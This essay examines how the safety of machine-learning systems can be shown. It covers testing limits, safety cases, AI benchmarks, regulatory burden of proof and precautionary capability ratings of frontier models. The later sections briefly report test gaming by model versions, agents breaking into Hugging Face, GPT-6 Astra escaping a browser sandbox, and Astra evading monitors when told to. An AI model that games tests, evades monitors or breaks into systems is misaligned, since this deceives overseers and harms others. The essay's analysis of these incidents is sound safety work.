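Some limits on harm are too strict for any road test to confirm. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving lorry on a motorway with an acceptable risk of one death in 10⁸ hours. To show that it meets this limit, a single lorry would have to drive for about 34,000 years without killing anyone.

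Dietterich instead suggests simulating dangerous moments far more often than they occur, then adjusting the risk estimate to match their real frequency. If the simulator makes other cars cut in front of the lorry 1,000 times as often as they do on the road, each resulting collision counts as a thousandth of a collision. In an example with software that detects runways, 57% of the samples chosen this way fell in regions where the detector failed, compared with 0.6% of ordinary random samples. The team could study the failures closely and still estimate how rare they were. But the adjustment needs an accurate model of normal traffic. If cars cut in ten times as often as the model assumes, the estimated risk from those encounters will be ten times too low.

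The emergency brake's limit can also be shown with far less testing. Showing directly that the car harms at most one pedestrian per 100 million miles would take 300 million miles without harming one. Under the invented figures used for the brake's requirements, the car stays within that limit if it fails in at most 2% of its encounters with pedestrians. Showing that takes only about 150 staged encounters on a track without a collision.

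The track test replaces the other 299,999,850 or so miles with assumptions. Somebody has to show that encounters happen once in a million miles, that half of the failures cause serious harm, and that the dummies on the track resemble people on the road. If encounters are three times as common, a car that just passes the test could injure three people per 100 million miles.

These assumptions belong in a safety case, which breaks the main claim ("the car meets the limit") into smaller claims, lists the evidence for each, and explains why they together support the main one. The count of 150 clean encounters supports one of the smaller claims, and a critic can see which of the others lack evidence.

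### Why aircraft can be approved at all

Aircraft must meet a limit that is far too strict to verify by testing. A failure that would prevent a safe landing must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole working life of all aircraft of that type, which means a probability of about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that the necessary billion hours of testing would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

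Someone who knows only that a system has run for n hours without failure can give only about even odds that it will run for another n. Aircraft engineers know more, because they have examined the design and construction in detail and have reasons to think that the software contains few faults or none. If this makes them 95% confident that there are no faults, a method called conservative Bayesian inference lets them expect another 10n hours without failure.

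The method is "conservative" because it assumes the worst about the remaining 5%. Before any testing, an engineer who is 95% sure that the software has no faults would put the chance of any number of failure-free hours at 95% or more. Testing raises that minimum only slightly, since after n failure-free hours the worst-case chance of another 10n is about 96%. Nearly all of the confidence comes from examining the design, so the result is only as reliable as that examination.

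Learned systems are at a disadvantage here. Zhao and colleagues show that prior knowledge can reduce the road testing a driverless car needs, if its design justifies strong expectations of safety. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can currently understand a learned component well enough to have such expectations. A pedestrian detector that misses 1% of people can't count as free of faults. Bloomfield and Rushby would instead base confidence in the system's safety on a simple guard.

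### Knowing that a system is safe, and being wrong

Kaas and Habli (2024) argue in *Assuring AI safety* that the claim a safety case supports, "this system is acceptably safe", describes a state of affairs. Their example is software that predicts when a hospital patient can breathe without a ventilator, where removing the tube too early or too late can do harm. They treat the claim that this software is acceptably safe as the same kind of claim as a statement about how many patients it wrongly declared ready. People have to decide beforehand how many such errors are acceptable, and that decision is a value judgement. Similarly, two people who agree about how strong a lift's cables are may disagree about whether the lift is safe enough, because one wants cables 100 times as strong as they need to be and the other insists on 1,000 times.

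Kaas and Habli also argue that a good safety case can give people knowledge, but only fallible knowledge. Even if the argument is sound by every reasonable standard, the system may turn out to be unsafe. They think infallible knowledge is impossible in practice for systems that use AI.

Later evidence can overturn a finding that software is safe. Suppose the software wrongly declares three of 400 test patients ready, and the limit is 2%. The upper bound on the error rate is about 1.9%, so the hospital has good reason to say that the software meets the limit. That claim may still be false if the hospital's own patients are older and sicker than those in the test, and the hospital could not tell this from the 400 results. Some philosophers would reply that a false claim was never knowledge. That seems right about the word "knowledge", but it changes little for the hospital.

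Multiplying the probabilities of all the smaller claims would give a single figure for confidence in the whole argument, but some of those probabilities would be guesses. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) reports Bloomfield and Rushby's argument that confidence cannot be reduced to one measurement. In the framework they introduced in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), people actively search for "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument might be wrong. For the brake, one defeater for the 150 clean encounters would be that no dummy wore reflective strips.

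*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a simple score for such a search, which is the share of defeaters that people have resolved. A score of 8 out of 10 shows that two defeaters remain, but not how much they matter, and a team can raise its score by adding ones that are easy to resolve. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to the most capable general-purpose models. It aims for at least comparative judgements, even if the method can't deliver an absolute probability that the main claim is true. A comparison may help a developer choose between two versions, but it can't show that either is within a limit.

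Argument cannot make up for some of the missing evidence. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a monitor that detects unfamiliar objects. Engineers can test it only on objects they have thought of and held back from training. The error rate they measure is valid if those objects are typical of the ones the system will encounter later, and nobody can check that before the system is in use. A safety case can state this assumption, which is better than reporting the error rate without it.

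### Is a high benchmark score a safety claim?

Developers of language models instead report safety mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 benchmarks and compares them with the methods of safety engineering.

Yu and colleagues found that 166 of the benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of answers that pass or fail. Many present this proportion as the probability of unsafe behaviour. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their grading. So most of the benchmarks measure neither the probability nor the severity of harm, the two ingredients of risk. 170 (81%) test only for kinds of harm that their designers already knew about, with triggers fixed in advance. The coding was done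 by hand, and they ask readers to treat the exact counts as indicative.

Suppose a model gives a safe answer to all 500 questions in a benchmark. The bound for a test without failures is 3/500, or 0.6%, so if users asked a million such questions a day, the result would be consistent with 6,000 unsafe answers a day. The bound also assumes that the 500 questions are a random sample of what users ask. They usually aren't, and somebody trying to misuse a model will look for questions that the benchmark left out.

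Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. On benchmarks, an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content, but requests for sexual content were over 100 times as common in real conversations. By their formula, about one query in 90,000 is an unrefused request about self-harm, and about one in 110 is an unrefused request for sexual content. Their published table gives a lower rate for sexual content, about one in 800, which is inconsistent with the table's inputs. These estimates leave out how much harm each unrefused request does, and including it could easily reverse which category ranks as worse.

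In another example, Yu and colleagues estimated a financial loss from a benchmark score. GPT-4 Turbo failed 0.6% of a benchmark's tests on copyright. They multiplied this by the share of queries that try to get round a model's restrictions (about 1%), the share of infringements that lead to legal action (0.2%), 3.6 million queries a year, and average damages of about $31,600. The result is roughly $10,000 a year for a medium-sized service, which they offer only as an order of magnitude. Four of the five numbers came from outside the benchmark, and the same score would mean a far larger loss for a service with far more users.

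They also ran a small benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers in distress. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The estimate depends on rough usage figures and an automated grader that agreed with an expert on 77% of 30 sampled answers. The two models would fare about the same under a limit on harm per conversation, but not under a limit on the total number of teenagers harmed.

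Benchmarks are useful for finding faults and comparing versions of a model. A bad score alone can show that a model is unsafe if the questions are realistic and the failures are serious. A good score supports a safety claim only when combined with a limit on harm, an estimate of how often people will ask such questions, a measure of how much each failure would harm them, and a reason to think the test resembles actual use. For most language models, nobody has published all four, so these models have not been shown to be safe.

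## What should be done when nobody can tell whether a system is safe?

If a surgical robot may cause at most one harm per million hours, 1,000 hours without hurting anyone are too few to show that it meets the limit, so the verdict is "not shown". This verdict leaves open whether the robot is dangerous and doesn't authorize its use, so a regulator still has to decide what to do with it. She can't simply wait for more evidence, because keeping the robot out of hospitals also affects patients.

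### Two ways to be wrong

The regulator can release a robot that is unsafe or withhold one that is safe. The first error is easier to see because it leaves injured patients who can complain, whereas nobody knows which patients would have lived if the withheld robot had operated on them.

Which error to risk depends on what each would cost. Suppose the regulator can also restrict the robot to a few hospitals where a surgeon stands ready to take over. With invented figures, the effect on lives per year, compared with ordinary surgery, might be:

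| | If the robot is safe | If the robot is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Full use | 10 saved | 90 lost |
| Restricted use | 3 saved | 7 lost |
| No use | 0 | 0 |

If p is the probability that the robot is unsafe, full use saves 10 − 100p lives a year on average and restricted use saves 3 − 10p. Full use is best when p is below about 8%, restricted use when it is between 8% and 30%, and no use when it is above 30%. At 20% the robot is probably safe, but the regulator should still restrict it. Restricted use also produces evidence about how the robot performs with patients, an advantage not included in these figures.

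Unfortunately, she can't determine p from 1,000 hours without harm, and two careful regulators might estimate it at 5% and 40%. One way to avoid this problem is to decide in advance who has to prove what. If neither safety nor danger can be shown, the robot is kept out of use when the manufacturer has to prove it safe, but allowed into full use when the regulator has to prove it dangerous.

Koopman and Widen, in the Safety-Critical Systems eJournal, quote a German ethics commission that in 2017 considered licensing automated cars unjustifiable unless they were expected to bring "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". Early fleets had driven too few miles to show a reduction in deaths. Americans have about one road death per 74 million miles, and when Koopman and Widen were writing, robotaxi companies claimed perhaps one to three million miles each. If regulators had demanded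 statistical proof of fewer deaths before allowing any driverless miles, Waymo could not have driven the 271 million that now show fewer serious crashes.

At the other extreme, some people would accept more deaths at first because faster development might save more people later. Koopman and Widen object that this glosses over the ethics of endangering people on the road now in the hope that the technology matures. The argument would also justify almost any number of deaths if the promised benefit were large enough, and that benefit is as unproven as the system's safety. It seems better to require strong evidence for full use and less evidence for restricted use, because restricted use does less damage if the system turns out to be unsafe.

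### A drug and a test car

In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Under the law at the time, the application would succeed automatically after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, had no proof that the drug was dangerous, but she found the evidence of its safety inadequate and kept asking for more. Late in 1961 doctors abroad linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, which affected thousands of children. Some were American, because the company had given trial supplies to more than a thousand doctors. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that a new drug could be sold only if the FDA explicitly approved it.

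Kelsey's decision would have been reasonable even if thalidomide had proved harmless. Americans had other sedatives, so withholding this one did them little harm. The same caution about the only treatment for a fatal disease would have been much harder to justify.

Regulators and companies have often relied on people to supervise self-driving cars. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's human supervisor had been looking at her phone. Koopman and Widen note that this death came well before one would expect from human drivers' fatality rates. When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, with the state's permission, it put two employees in each car and drove only in daylight and good weather, at no more than 25 mph. These restrictions could be expected to reduce the harm the cars could do, even without knowing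 their true crash rate.

Releasing a system in stages limits the damage from faults that affect every copy. Koopman and Widen give the examples of a bad software update and a power cut that disables traffic signals, either of which could cause many severe crashes at once. Suppose a fleet of 10,000 cars drives 1,000 miles per car each week, and an update causes one serious crash per 100,000 miles. There will be about 100 crashes in the first week if every car gets the update, but only about one if 100 cars get it. A fault that causes one crash per 10 million miles has only a 1% chance of causing a crash among those 100 cars that week, so the company has to keep monitoring after the wider release.

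### "Cannot rule out" and "has reached"

Developers of general-purpose AI models make similar decisions about dangerous capabilities. They set a threshold, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, and apply stronger safeguards to models that reach it. Sometimes they apply those safeguards without having found that a model has reached the threshold.

In May 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applied a set of protections called ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 before it had determined whether the model needed them. The protections include classifiers that block dangerous answers and tighter security against theft of the model. Models need them once they pass a threshold, the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*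 (2025) explains that Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some relevant tests, so the company could not rule out that it needed ASL-3. Anthropic was still trying to find out, and noted that this takes longer as models approach a threshold.

According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company's policy also requires the higher standard for any model that Anthropic has not yet determined to be sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic must therefore show that a model is too weak to be dangerous before applying a lower standard. A reader of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was confused about how a model that had "reached ASL-3" differed from one treated as if it had. ASL-3 is a standard of protection that Anthropic can apply to any model, and applying it doesn't establish whether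 the model has passed the capability threshold.

OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent "High" in biology in July 2025, although its *ChatGPT agent* system card states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. On ten hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, the agent got four right, while an earlier model averaged 1.5. But invited experts found that it still gave wrong details that could set back semi-experienced users by months. OpenAI reasoned that several improvements that each looked minor could together push a model over the "High" threshold. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI researcher who could not say for sure that the model had this ability, but who believed that releasing it without safeguards against that risk would have been "deeply irresponsible".

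OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) makes the reasoning more explicit. The model was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, meaning roughly that it could remove the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working at scale. OpenAI used three tests, and considered passing all of them necessary but not sufficient for the rating. Earlier models had each failed at least one, but GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three. This did not prove that it had the capability, because the tests lacked the active defences and clutter of real networks, but OpenAI could no longer rule the capability out.

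Such tests can't establish that a model is dangerous, and they can clear it only if the testers elicited its best performance. The ChatGPT agent card warns that test results are a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because better prompting or further training might reveal more. A model's failure on a test is therefore weaker evidence that it lacks a capability than it seems.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

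"Critical", the highest cybersecurity level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, covers models that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. It also covers models that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. Models rated High need sufficient safeguards before release, and models rated Critical also need them during development.

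OpenAI made two statements about GPT-6 Astra less than a month apart, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026).

| | 7 August 2026 | 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | OpenAI "cannot rule out" Critical | OpenAI believes Astra meets Critical |
| Definition of Critical | Either of the two abilities | The same |
| Evidence | Preliminary tests and expert assessments | Working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system |
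| Development | Work on Astra paused where security fell short | A large training run for future versions restarted; some smaller runs still on hold |

Between the two statements, OpenAI learned that Astra had built a chain of exploits that broke out of a browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. While being tested on 20 recently disclosed flaws, Astra also found and used two others that nobody had known about. OpenAI used this newer set because Astra's perfect score on an older benchmark might have come partly from memory. These findings are OpenAI's own, although its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions that an outside company, Irregular, also tested the model.

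OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra had reached Critical. This order is easier to understand given that the company had been unsure whether its safeguards were good enough, as well as whether Astra was capable of serious attacks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, said that OpenAI wanted more evidence of aligned behaviour, meaning that models act as intended, before it restarted the run. The company had also paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, an incident that did not involve Astra, so not all the pauses were a response to Astra's rating.

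The same document sets a burden of proof on a much smaller scale. When OpenAI's monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

The finding that Astra "has reached Critical" is about its capability, and OpenAI still considered the model safe enough to release with safeguards. It released Astra on 3 September and limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group. The safeguards remained uncertain, since Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to, according to the system card. A note added on 9 September warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

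According to the Russian news outlet The Insider (2026), OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in late September after further incidents with its agents, and resumed in October with stronger protection and the models cut off from the internet. On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model also rated Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that a few vetted customers got access first, and that more would follow over the next few weeks.

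### A place for uncertainty in regulation

The EU's AI Act sorts systems by their level of risk, which it defines as the probability of harm combined with its severity. *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) argues that this kind of definition doesn't cover everything a regulator needs to consider. Risk, as people usually understand it, requires a meaningful probability, though a range will do. Sometimes people can list the possible outcomes but can't give even a useful range of probabilities for them. The paper calls this severe uncertainty.

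Risk can be broken down into the source of harm, the people and property exposed to it, and how vulnerable they are. For an earthquake, these are the shaking, the number of people in the area and the strength of the buildings. All three are hard to estimate for a general-purpose model. It can do things its developers never trained it to do, its users keep finding new purposes for it, and nobody knows in advance who those users will affect. For example, anyone can foresee that somebody will trick a model into writing malware, but it is unclear how to estimate the probability of this before the model is widely used.

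Zanotti and colleagues therefore want talk of AI risk to "make room" for uncertainty, including uncertainty that nobody can quantify. They don't propose a new legal category. A regulator could let assessors write "not known" for a probability and impose interim restrictions when they do. Otherwise an assessor who has no idea may write "low", and readers couldn't distinguish that from a "low" based on years of records. Tech Policy Press' *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* makes a related complaint that the Act's label for general-purpose AI gives a false sense of certainty about what such systems are.

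As a Bayesian would point out, an assessor can always state a degree of belief, and she may need one to choose between options. But the regulator also needs to know whether a month of testing would change that number much. The three-part breakdown helps here too, because a regulator can reduce exposure and vulnerability without knowing the probability of a failure. For example, the regulator could first allow a care robot in ten homes instead of ten thousand, and only with residents who are steady on their feet.

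### When should a precaution end?

The obvious objection is that "not known" would apply to nearly everything new, because nobody can rule out every danger, and precautions might then accumulate indefinitely. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same precautionary rating in biology as ChatGPT agent, again without definitive evidence, and was still treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology in February 2026. Precautions also have drawbacks. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing it monitored, and both companies acknowledge that their safeguards sometimes block legitimate work.

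Whoever imposes a precaution should name the evidence that would justify lifting it. Anthropic partly did this when it said it might remove or adjust ASL-3 if it concluded that Claude Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. A developer could also name the test results that would justify such a conclusion. OpenAI's Astra card gives provisional numbers of this kind for the Critical level in biology. On one test of predicting how mutations affect proteins, the indicative threshold is 0.60 and Astra's best score was 0.40. OpenAI consulted 14 outside experts and still calls setting such thresholds difficult.

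The tests may also need replacing. OpenAI retired one biology test partly because some versions of the model had inferred from a file setting that each question had a single right answer. A developer that can change the test can also move the threshold to suit itself, so it should publish the reason for each change, preferably before it knows how the next model scores.

It must also be possible to collect the evidence while the restriction is in force. Showing that the surgical robot meets its limit takes 3 million hours of use without harm. If the regulator allows only ten robots, each working 2,000 hours a year, a restriction meant to be temporary will last 150 years. She could instead raise the permitted hours as the robots accumulate hours without harm. After the first 1,000 such hours she would allow another 1,000, then 2,000, then 4,000, and she would stop the robots to investigate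 if one hurt anyone. Twelve doublings are enough to pass 3 million hours. At each step, even if the harm rate were at the 95% upper bound given the record so far, the robots would be expected to cause about three harms before the next review if nobody stopped them.

Whether three is tolerable depends on the harm. It may be tolerable for a bruise, but the regulator might want smaller steps for a death. No number of trials would be acceptable for an engineered pandemic, so the evidence has to come from sources other than use, such as tests of the safeguards or of harmless substitute tasks. If nobody can name obtainable evidence that would justify lifting a restriction, the restriction is a permanent ban, and the regulator should defend it as one.
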